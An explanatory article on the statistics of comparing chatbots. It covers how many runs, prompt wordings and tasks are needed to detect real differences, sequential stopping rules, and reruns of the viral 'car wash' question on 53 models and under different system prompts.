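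A reader who prefers A's speeches 70% of the time in the long run needs about 47 pairs for 80% power, and one who prefers them 60% of the time needs about 194. Another reader with different taste could reach a different result with the same speeches.

Ratings carry more information than a pass or a fail because they show how good each answer was. Miller's rule also applies to ratings. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a difference of one point takes about 36 runs per model, and a difference of two points takes about nine. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests the Mann-Whitney U test, among others, for such comparisons. This test uses only the order of the ratings. If all four of A's ratings are higher than all four of B's, the p-value is again 2/70.

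Counts behave in much the same way. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how many brands chatbots name when users ask for recommendations. In simulations of a large difference between two sets of answers, five runs each gave a statistical power of only 0.15 to 0.19, and reaching 0.8 took 15 to 25 runs. These figures need some caution because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method and had to correct the paper's first version, in which some results came from synthetic data.

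The corrected version no longer recommends a fixed number of runs. Across 250 different questions, whose answers named very different numbers of brands, one or two runs were enough to tell the questions apart reliably. Across five versions of a single question about gifts, even five runs were not. Żatuchin advises running a small pilot and using

n = 4 × variance between runs / variance between the things compared.

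The 4 corresponds to a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in the averages reflects real differences. The number of runs needed depends on the two variances, so no single number suits every comparison, and a small pilot may estimate those variances badly. For the gift question, the 95% interval for the reliability of five runs was 0 to 0.52.

Another approach is to keep adding runs until the average settles. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) describes a model that rated one image 5,000 times. The researchers drew random subsets of n ratings and found that the spread of the subset averages shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as theory predicts. They chose 50 runs per image because the curve looked nearly flat by then, but the spread at 200 runs would still be half the spread at 50. Whether 50 is enough depends on how small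 a difference the test has to find.

### Stopping as soon as one model is ahead

These calculations assume that the tester chooses the number of runs in advance, but people often check after every run and stop when the result looks clear. Suppose two models both have a pass rate of 0.5, and someone runs them side by side until A is two passes ahead. The chance that this happens within 20 runs each is 53%. If the tester looked only after the twentieth run, the chance of A being at least two passes ahead would be 32%.

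Significance tests have the same problem. Every check is another chance for a lucky streak to look significant, and a tester who stops there never sees the streak fade. Miller gives an example in which the success rate is 50% and the change being tested has no effect. A tester who checks after every observation, up to 150, and stops at the first significant result will get a false alarm 26.1% of the time instead of 5%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates how the risk grows with the number of equally spaced checks.

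| Checks at the 5% level | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 100% |

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold at every check. Miller's thresholds are 2.9% for one check before the final one, 1.4% for five and 1.0% for ten. A tester who plans eight runs per model and one check halfway can therefore stop early after a perfect split of four runs per model, which has a p-value of 2.86%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to benchmarks, adding questions in batches. The method requires the tester to fix the number of checks beforehand.

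Other sequential tests allow a check after every run. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, developed one for a commercial platform that compares versions of websites. It stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20, meaning the data are 20 times more probable under a range of possible differences than under no difference. If there is no difference, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks.

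A simplified version needs only a pocket calculator. The tester starts with the number 1 and runs A and B side by side, multiplying the number by 1.4 when only A passes and by 0.6 when only B passes, and leaving it unchanged after a tie. If the number reaches 20, the tester concludes that A is better. Nine wins for A before any for B are enough to reach it. The factors are 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5. When only one model passes, it is A 70% of the time if the pass rates are 0.7 and 0.5, and 50% of the time if the models are equal. With true pass rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the test takes roughly 75 runs per model on average. The tester should set a maximum number of runs and report no verdict if the test reaches it.

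Sequential tests can save many runs when the result is clear. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of checking whether an agent's pass rate is still 0.9 or has dropped to 0.8. A fixed test takes about 109 runs, while a sequential test takes an average of 52 if the rate is still 0.9 and 34 if it has dropped. The 34 looks too low, since the standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases, but 54 is still about half of 109.

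A tester can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops once the interval around the estimate is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trials with about 200 questions and ten runs of each question, it would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, while changing scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings averaged 73% for pass-or-fail results and 95% for continuous scores. When a model almost never succeeds, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so it tests longer, because a single rare success can matter a great deal.

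### How many runs evaluators use

Published advice on repeats usually concerns whole benchmarks. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 105 math problems. They ran each model three times for every combination of language (English or Spanish) and prompt (asking for the answer directly or for step-by-step reasoning). They used a temperature of 0.7 and checked all the answers by hand.

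The study compared the ranking from each single run with the ranking from all three. In 10 of 12 comparisons, apparently three runs in each of the four settings, at least one pair of models changed places. Using two runs removed about 83% of these swaps, so the study recommends at least two runs, and a third for high-precision work.

The 10 out of 12 figure exaggerates the instability, because eight models form 28 pairs and one swap between close rivals was enough to count a slice as unstable. Grok 4 scored 79.7% overall and o3-mini 77.5%, a gap that wasn't statistically significant. Every significant difference from Grok 4 remained significant when the researchers used one run instead of three.

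The evidence for using two runs is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers judged each two-run ranking against a three-run ranking that included the same two runs. A fresh set of runs might have produced a different order. Two runs per model are far too few for a single prompt, since even a perfect split between the models gives a p-value of 0.33.

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition math problems, and 8 times on MATH Level 5, another math test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 16 runs produce 3,168 answers per model. Epoch AI reports that the scores still have a standard error of about 2 to 3 points, mainly because the choice of questions adds uncertainty that repeats can't remove.

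Evaluators tend to repeat small tests more than large ones. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), the company Artificial Analysis ran a 30-question math test ten times in fall 2025 but ran MMLU Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, only once. The paper warns that treating repeats of one question as separate questions makes p-values unreliable. At temperature zero, for example, extra runs mostly reproduce the same answers and add no new evidence about the rest of the task.

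Some evaluators measure the noise between runs before they choose how many times to repeat each question. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot in which a model answers 100 random questions ten times each. The evaluators then pick enough repeats that the variance between runs, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the variance between questions. This method doesn't work for a single prompt because there is no variance between questions to compare with.

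## How many wordings and tasks are needed, and how should a fixed budget be split?

Even from 100 runs of the train question in one wording, you can learn almost nothing about how a chatbot handles other wordings or other timetable problems. Finding out which chatbot is better at timetables in general takes more prompts, and when time is limited, each extra prompt means fewer runs of the others.

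### What repeats can't average out

Suppose a tester gives two models the same m prompts, runs each prompt k times on each model, and subtracts one model's average pass rate from the other's. The variance of this estimated difference is

W/m + S/(mk).

W is the variance across prompts of the true difference between A and B, so it is large if A is far ahead on some prompts and far behind on others. S is the sampling variance within a prompt, the average of p(1 − p) for model A plus the same average for model B. More runs per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. The formula comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, Anthropic, November 2024), which applies standard experiment design to language model tests.

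For example, suppose W = 0.09 and S = 0.4. A's true lead over B then varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the leads follow a bell curve and average 10 points, B is actually better on 37% of the prompts. The table shows four ways to split 100 runs per model.

| Prompts | Runs of each prompt | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.09 + 0.004 = 0.094 | 0.31 |
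| 5 | 20 | 0.018 + 0.004 = 0.022 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0045 + 0.004 = 0.0085 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0009 + 0.004 = 0.0049 | 0.07 |

With a single prompt, even a million runs would leave a standard error of 0.30. If new prompts take no extra effort, the best plan is always to run each one once. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites a similar, much older finding from search engine testing. For the same judging effort, covering more search topics can improve a comparison (Sanderson and Zobel; Webber and colleagues).

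*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise. Suppose the pass rates on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one run per question, the variance of a single result is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. At temperature zero, each pass rate moves to 0 or 1. The variance is still 1/4, but it all comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it.

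### When a new prompt takes more effort than another run

New prompts are rarely free. The tester has to think of a task and work out the right answer, while another run takes only a click and a glance. Suppose a new prompt takes c times as much effort as one more run on both models. A tester with enough effort for B runs can then afford m = B/(c + k) prompts, and the variance becomes

(W + S/k) × (c + k) / B = (Wc + S + Wk + Sc/k) / B.

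Only Wk and Sc/k depend on the number of runs. Their product is always WSc, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting Wk = Sc/k gives

k = √(c × S/W).

With W = 0.09 and S = 0.4, the best number of runs is about 2.1 × √c.

| Effort for a new prompt, compared with one more run | Best number of runs per prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The same | 2 |
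| 2 times | 3 |
| 5 times | 5 |
| 10 times | 7 |
| 20 times | 9 |

The exact number of runs per prompt matters little. If a new prompt takes five times the effort of a run, then for the same total effort, using three runs per prompt instead of five raises the standard error by 3%, and using ten raises it by 7%. But running each prompt only once raises it by 32%.

### Giving both models the same prompts

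In a paired design, every model answers the same prompts. Everyday comparisons are often unpaired. Someone uses one chatbot for a week and another the week after, then compares their impressions. If the second week's tasks happen to be harder, the second chatbot will look worse.

Suppose half of a person's tasks are easy, with pass rates of 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B, and half are hard, with pass rates of 0.35 and 0.25. A leads by 10 points on every task, so W is 0. If each model gets its own random tasks, differences in difficulty add 0.09 to each model's variance. The table shows how many tasks each model must answer to detect the 10-point lead with 80% power.

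| Design | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model | 373 | 188 |
| The same tasks for both | 232 | 47 |

Pairing removes the noise from task difficulty and repeats reduce the noise from sampling, so the two work best together. This example is the most favorable case for pairing because one model's lead is the same on every task. In practice, some tasks suit one model more than the other, and pairing can't remove that variation.

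*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the same pattern in HumanEval, a test with 164 coding problems. For two typical models that each solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points for statistical significance. Pairing alone, or averaging many answers per problem alone, lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2–4 points.

This also explains why researchers disagree about repeats. Zhou found that unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval around a model's score on 99 programming problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. If a new problem costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per problem with Zhou's variances is about 0.53 × √c, so repeats aren't worthwhile unless new problems cost several times as much as runs. Zhou therefore recommends running a pilot with two or three runs per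 problem and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Wang, however, found that sampling noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and that averaging several answers helps a lot.

Zhou measured the precision of one model's score, which depends heavily on how many hard problems the test includes, and used a low temperature of 0.3, which reduces sampling noise. Wang measured the difference between two models on the same questions, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. On MATH-500, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as sampling did. S is then more than four times W, as in the invented example above, so the best number of runs is at least 2 × √c.

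A worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* assumes that two models' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and that there is no sampling noise. It gives W as 1/9, so detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 questions. But these assumptions actually give a W of 1/12, which reduces the number of questions to 727. The paper's advice that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since most models have some sampling noise.

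### Many wordings of one question, or many questions

The formula assumes that every prompt is an independent draw, but twenty rewordings of the train question all test the same problem. They can show that A is better at that question however a user phrases it. To show that A is better at timetables, the tester needs different timetable problems, and even those would give little evidence about whether A is better at poems.

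Suppose that W = 0.09, with 0.06 from differences between questions and 0.03 from differences between wordings of the same question. The table shows the standard error of A's estimated lead, both on one question across all its wordings and on the whole kind of task. Each design uses 100 runs per model.

| Design | This question | This kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question, 1 wording, 100 runs | 0.18 | 0.31 |
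| 1 question, 20 wordings, 5 runs each | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 20 questions, 1 wording, 5 runs each | – | 0.09 |
| 20 questions, 5 wordings, 1 run each | – | 0.085 |
| 100 questions, 1 wording, 1 run each | – | 0.07 |

Testing a model on twenty wordings of one question gives a precise estimate of its performance on that question but barely improves the estimate for the wider task. Replacing repeated runs of one wording with new wordings reduces the error slightly and never increases it, as long as the wordings mean the same thing. So someone who plans to run a prompt five times might as well word it five ways.

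Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this trade-off. They gave GPT-3.5 trivia questions and measured how well disagreement among its answers predicted that an answer was wrong, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Six runs of one wording scored 79.0, twelve runs of one wording scored 83.5, and one run of each of six wordings scored 84.9. On a second set of questions, six wordings raised the score less, from 66.8 to 69.6. The models are old, and the score measures how well disagreement predicts errors, not how accurate the answers are.

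Repeating the same prompt can make a result look more reliable than it is. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) used Q-sorts, a method in which respondents rank statements, to study the values that models express. Three to five runs of the same prompt gave fairly stable results. But across paraphrases of the prompt, GPT-5.1's average rankings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

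Counting related results as independent also makes an estimate look more precise than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error for Anthropic models was three times the one that ignored this grouping (1.34 against 0.44). Zhou found that treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 separate results made the interval for new problems about half as wide as it should be. Twenty wordings of one question therefore count as one task when the conclusion is about a kind of task.

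### How the variance divides in practice

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on the model, the prompt and chance. In December 2025 they asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times per model, for 12,000 answers in total. A program scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these scores for each answer and counted its ideas.

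| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Sampling | 11% | 34% |
| Certain prompts suiting certain models | 12% | about 11% |

The 36% for prompts comes mostly from differences in strategy, not paraphrasing. Five of the prompts used different strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and some of these raised originality considerably. The four prompts with only small changes, such as a rewording or added typos, scored about the same as the basic prompt.

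Prompts that help every model equally also don't affect a paired comparison of two models. The last row matters because it covers prompts whose effect depends on the model. Grok 4.1, for example, ranked first with the "most creative person" prompt and as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. For originality, this variance is slightly larger than the sampling variance, so the best number of runs is about 0.9 × √c. For the number of ideas, the sampling variance is three times as large as the variance in the last row, and the best number is about 1.8 × √c. Someone comparing originality should therefore spend more of their time on new prompts than someone counting ideas.

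The study used only one task, and Haase and colleagues expect the shares to differ for coding and math. The shares also depend on which models and prompts the researchers chose. Twelve very different models will produce a larger model share than two similar ones. Each originality score averages all the ideas in an answer, often dozens, so the 11% understates how much individual ideas vary.

On knowledge questions, the choice of questions usually matters most. Messing compared ways of dividing a fixed number of model calls on MMLU among questions, prompt versions and repeats. Repeating every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan, based on a 30-question pilot, that used all the remaining questions before adding new prompt versions. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in reasoning tests to repeats. But its analysis leaves about a quarter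 of the variance unexplained, and that quarter probably includes most of the chance variation on individual questions.

In July 2026, engineers at Indeed, a job search company, published a simulation comparing more inputs with more repeats. Their simulated model sorted inputs into four categories and was right 70% of the time. The table shows the average width of the 95% interval around the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

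| Inputs | 1 run each | 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

With 200 inputs and two runs each, the interval was also 9.0 points wide. A second run narrowed it as much as a new input did because the simulated model's chance of being right hardly depended on the input. Differences between inputs accounted for only 2.5% of the variance of a single result, which Indeed's engineers note is extremely low.

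They found a much wider range in real data. They compared small models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, and the share of variance that came from differences between questions ranged from about 0 to 0.89. For Gemma 3 12B, the instruction raised the math score by 42 points, and using five runs per question instead of one narrowed the interval around that gain by 3%. For Qwen 3 8B, the difference was 1 point, and five runs narrowed the interval by 54%.

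Indeed's engineers recommend starting with three or five runs per input if the budget allows, then using the results to decide whether more would help. This suits testers with a fixed set of inputs, but those who can easily write new tasks will usually gain more from doing that. The engineers also warn against scoring each input by majority vote unless the real system will use one. If a model is right 70% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time, so the score would overstate a user's chance of getting a correct answer.

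### Getting more from the same number of runs

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the range of scores across 100 prompt templates on a benchmark, using only as many runs as it takes to test two to four templates in full. It runs a small sample of template and question pairs, chosen so that all templates appear about equally often, and so do all questions. It then fits a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the template's helpfulness minus the question's difficulty, and uses this model to predict the missing results.

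The method estimates percentiles of the scores as well as their average. A user who is bad at writing prompts might get a score near the 5th percentile, and an expert might get one near the 95th. On MMLU, the best and worst of 100 templates were typically about 10 points apart within a single subject, but the gap was much smaller when scores were averaged over all 57 subjects. Llama 3 70B Instruct was the best of the 15 models with every template.

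PromptEval assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. The Wharton study of polite prompts instead found large effects in different directions on different questions. This matters less for the average scores PromptEval estimates, but it means the method can't identify the best prompt for a particular question.

Another approach is to give more runs to the questions with the most variable results. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes a small pilot followed by extra runs in proportion to each question's standard deviation. A question with a pass rate of 0.5 would get five runs for every three that go to a question with a pass rate of 0.9. If a question had only two pilot runs and they agreed, the method would treat it as perfectly stable, so the pilot can't be too small. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a newer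 method for dividing a budget between tasks and repeats. With 1,100 answers per model on a coding benchmark, the method's intervals were a median of 31% narrower than those from choosing at random.

### A plan for one hour

Suppose someone has an hour to find out which of two chatbots is better at timetable problems. Writing a short task with a known answer and two rewordings takes two minutes, and pasting a prompt into both chatbots and checking the answers takes one minute. A new task therefore takes twice as long as another run, and the formula gives three runs per task. The table shows the smallest gap in pass rates they could detect with 80% power, using a new wording for each run and the same invented variances as before (0.06 between questions, 0.03 between wordings and 0.4 for sampling).

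| Tasks | Runs per task on each chatbot | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 46 points |
| 15 | 2 | 41 points |
| 12 | 3 | 40 points |
| 10 | 4 | 41 points |
| 5 | 10 | 53 points |

The best plan is 12 tasks with three wordings each, or 36 prompts and 72 answers. These figures allow for the extra uncertainty of estimating the noise from only a few tasks, which is why five tasks do so badly.

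The tester should choose tasks typical of what they need, write all the tasks and correct answers before running any, and start a fresh conversation for every run. For each task, they subtract B's number of correct answers from A's, which gives a result between −3 and 3. A spreadsheet can then calculate the average and standard deviation of the 12 results. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the average is more than 0.64 standard deviations from zero.

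A simpler but less sensitive method is to count the tasks each chatbot won and ignore ties. If all 12 tasks have a winner, one chatbot must win at least 10, and if only eight have a winner, it must win all eight.

With one run per wording, the plan can't show whether a chatbot failed because of the wording or by chance. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of prompt sensitivity, treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper limit. To find out whether one wording is the problem, the tester would have to run it several more times.

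A 40-point gap is large, for example a pass rate of 0.85 against 0.45. The invented variances may be too pessimistic for similar models. Wang found that the variance of the difference between two models' single answers is usually about p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, compared with 0.49 here. If all the variances were about half as large, the smallest detectable gap would be about 29 points. Two leading chatbots will often be closer than that, so the most likely result of the hour is no significant difference, which doesn't show that they are equally good.

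Detecting a 10-point gap with the original variances would take about 160 tasks and more than 13 hours. A script that sends the prompts and checks the answers saves more time than a better plan. With the script, the tester could spend the whole hour writing 30 tasks. Running each task 12 times, four for each wording, would reduce the smallest detectable gap to about 17 points.

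## What happened when the viral car wash question was asked ten times?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post soon reached the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

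Other people tried the question and posted screenshots, some of which seemed to show that one chatbot was smarter than the rest. Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi* describes posts in which Google's Gemini does best and ChatGPT gets the question wrong. Naaz's *Claude beats ChatGPT, Gemini with logical solution to real-life problem* describes a video with over 2 million views in which Claude answers correctly while ChatGPT and Gemini recommend walking. The woman who made the video tried each chatbot once and called Claude her favorite.

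### One run, then ten

Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, put the question to 53 models, and Wunderlich reports the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper used no system prompt and kept each model's default settings. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field. Opper asked each model once, then ten more times.

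In the first run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". The table groups the models by their results in the ten reruns.

| Correct out of ten | Models | Of these, correct in the first run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of Gemini: 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 (GPT-5, GLM-5, Grok 4.1 with reasoning) | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 (including GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro) | 2 |
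| 1 or 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 | 33 (including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 1 |

The overall pass rate barely changed, from 20.8% in the first run (11 of 53) to 20.0% in the reruns (106 of 530). Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" in the reruns, but was comparing the 11 models that passed the first run with the 5 that passed all ten reruns, a much stricter standard.

The 11 models that passed the first run got 82 of their 110 reruns right, so their score fell from 100% to 75%. The 42 that failed it got 24 of their 420 reruns right, so their score rose from 0% to 6%. Both changes are regression towards the mean.

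Asking each model once gave a good estimate of the overall pass rate. If each model's true pass rate were its share of correct reruns, asking all 53 models once more would give 10.6 correct answers on average, and typically between 9 and 12. A single run was less reliable for particular models. GLM-4.7 failed the first run and then got six of ten reruns right, while Perplexity's Sonar passed the first run and then failed all ten.

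### How many contrasts held up?

There are 462 ways to pair a model that passed the first run (11 models) with one that failed it (42 models). A screenshot of any of these pairs could have shown one model beating the other. The table shows how the pairs compared in the reruns, using Fisher's exact test at the 5% level for significance.

| Result over ten runs each | Contrasts |
|---|---|
| The same model did better, and the difference is significant | 351 |
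| The same model did better, but the difference isn't significant | 65 |
| The two models tied | 34 |
| The other model did better | 12 |

The model that won the first run was still ahead after the ten reruns in 416 contrasts (90%). The other 46 (10%) tied or reversed. Of these, 42 involve Sonar, which scored zero on the reruns and so couldn't beat any model. The remaining four involve Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro, which got five and four of their ten reruns right.

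These figures compare totals over ten runs. Someone who checked a contrast by running each model once more would see the same contrast about 70% of the time. Both models would give the same answer in 28% of checks, and the contrast would reverse in about 1.5%. So a single rerun would often fail to reproduce a contrast, even though most of the original contrasts correctly showed which model did better.

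The contrasts between models persisted in the reruns because most models had a pass rate near 0 or 1 on this prompt. Thirty-three never chose "drive" and five always did, so 38 of the 53 gave the same answer all ten times. On average, two runs of the same model disagreed 11% of the time. Sampling accounted for about a third of the variance of a single answer, and differences between the models accounted for the rest.

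The 90% figure is much less precise than 462 contrasts would suggest, because they all come from the same 53 first answers. One lucky answer from Sonar made 42 of them tie or reverse. Without Sonar, only 4 of 420 contrasts (1%) would have tied or reversed. If two more of the models that scored zero had been lucky in the first run, 24% would have tied or reversed.

Opper also published all its results, whereas people choose which screenshots to post, so contrasts on social media probably hold up less often. Many of the 53 models are small or old, and few people would compare them with a flagship model. The figure applies to one wording of one question, and changing the wording of this question has a large effect on the answers.

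Opper lists Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, once with an "EU" label that probably marks European servers, so the two entries serve as a rough control. The plain entry got four of ten right and the EU entry got two. At those rates, someone who asked each once would get one right answer and one wrong answer 44% of the time, even though the two are apparently the same model.

### Claude against Gemini

Opper's data also help explain how one screenshot could favor Gemini and another Claude. The test included nine Claude models and eight Gemini entries, or 72 possible Claude-Gemini pairs. In the first run, Gemini was right and Claude wrong in 24 pairs, and the reverse was true in 5. All 29 differences persisted in the reruns.

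Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten to zero, and Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by the same score. Both results are highly significant, and a post about either could be accurate. But a post that names only "Claude" and "Gemini" leaves out the model versions, which determine the winner. Running the same two models ten more times wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same model would win again.

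### What the test doesn't prove

A ten-out-of-ten score is compatible with a pass rate as low as 0.69, so Opper's test doesn't show that the five top models always answer correctly. A score of zero also doesn't show that a model can't answer correctly, because a model with a pass rate of 0.05 would fail ten runs in a row 60% of the time. Sonar had no correct reruns but had answered correctly in the first run, which contradicts Wunderlich's statement that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models with no correct reruns.

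Some of the correct answers came with poor reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model, chose "drive" every time. In the answers that Opper published, nine of its ten explanations call driving more convenient, and none mentions that walking would leave the car behind. The larger Gemini 2.0 Flash chose "walk" all ten times. The two models gave opposite answers in every run, but this is weak evidence that the smaller one understands the problem better.

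Sonar and Sonar Pro, which search the web before they answer, discussed whether walking pollutes more than driving because of the food that replaces the calories burned. Wunderlich says Sonar Pro chose "drive" only because of this argument, which is nearly right, but one of Sonar Pro's four correct answers also points out that a person who walks arrives without the car. Differences in the search results between runs might also explain why Sonar's first answer differed from the next ten.

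Opper also had a data company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people with the same two choices, and 71.5% chose "drive". That beats 46 of the 53 models in Opper's table, where five models got ten out of ten and two got eight. Wunderlich gives the number as 48, which is how many models missed at least one of the ten. Wunderlich also writes that only one model per provider passed the first run, but the same article lists three from Google and two each from xAI and Perplexity.

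The comparison with people has a more basic problem, which is that the two percentages measure different things. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the share of people who chose "drive", while GPT-5's seven out of ten is the share of runs in which one model did. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 is about as reliable as the average person, but most people who chose "drive" would probably choose it every time, whereas GPT-5's answer varied between runs. GPT-5's score is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 35% to 93%. Even ten out of ten isn't quite enough to show that a model beats 71.5%, since the interval for a perfect score starts at 69%.

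### The same question with other instructions

Jo, an independent researcher, noticed that an interview-coaching app called InterviewMate answered "drive" while every ordinary chatbot answered "walk". The app's system prompt had several parts, so Jo tested which of them made the difference. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a temperature of 0.7. In the question, the car wash was 100 meters away.

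The most effective part was a set of four steps called STAR, for situation, task, action and result, which the model had to work through in its answer. Another part was a profile of a made-up user whose car was parked in her driveway. In March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) repeated the test on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compared the short STAR prompt with InterviewMate's real prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines and still contained the STAR steps.

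| Model | Instructions | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Act as an expert advisor | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Advisor and user profile | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Advisor and STAR steps | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Advisor, STAR steps and user profile | 19 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | All of these and extra background | 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Advisor and STAR steps | 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate's full prompt, first profile | 0 |
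| Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate's full prompt, second profile | 6 |

The large differences are convincing. The gap between 17 and 6 correct answers out of 20 has a p-value of 0.001, and when Jo ran Sonnet 4.6 another 100 times with the short STAR prompt, it was right every time. Jo credits the user profile with 10 percentage points and the extra background with 5, but these small gains aren't convincing because they amount to only two runs and one run out of 20. Even the difference between 17 and 20 has a p-value of 0.23.

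With no instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 of Jo's runs and all ten of Opper's. With the right instructions, it answered correctly in all 20. Its pass rate on this question can therefore be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on instructions that a chatbot's user normally never sees. One app could consistently get the question right while another app running the same model consistently gets it wrong.

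Jo's explanation is that the STAR steps make the model write down the goal before it reaches a conclusion. In all 17 correct answers with the advisor role and STAR steps, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it described the task in terms of the person. The longer prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", and in one manual test the answer opened with "Short answer: Walk" and ended by recommending driving. Competing instructions could plausibly have caused the failures, but Jo didn't test this by removing them one at a time.

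Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive" and gave every condition a score of zero, because most answers discuss both. Jo replaced the word search with patterns that match a recommendation.

When Jo tested InterviewMate's prompt with the original profile in March, Sonnet 4.6 answered "walk" in all 20 runs. Jo concluded that the original "drive" answer wasn't reproducible either, and withdrew the claim that the first study had validated the app's design. The experiments were still useful, even though a lucky answer had prompted them.

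*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six phrasings of the question, with the car wash 100 meters away, and scored how strongly each model favored one answer over the other. Six models preferred "walk" for every phrasing. The seventh, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" for every phrasing, although it had chosen "drive" only once in ten runs for Opper. Either test alone would have made its preference look settled. The two tests used different distances, wordings and scoring methods, and it is unclear which of these caused the reversal.

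That study also suggests why the question is hard. Hiding or contradicting the distance made every model more likely to answer "drive", while changing the goal of washing the car had smaller and inconsistent effects. The models' answers seem to depend mainly on the distance. The need to bring the car makes them somewhat less likely to recommend walking, but doesn't rule it out.

### Later reruns

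Opper later put the question to 50 models on a polling site it had built. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of the 49 votes were for walking, so 27% of the models chose "drive", compared with 21% in the original first run. GLM-5 voted to walk after choosing "drive" in eight of its ten earlier runs, a change that chance alone could explain.

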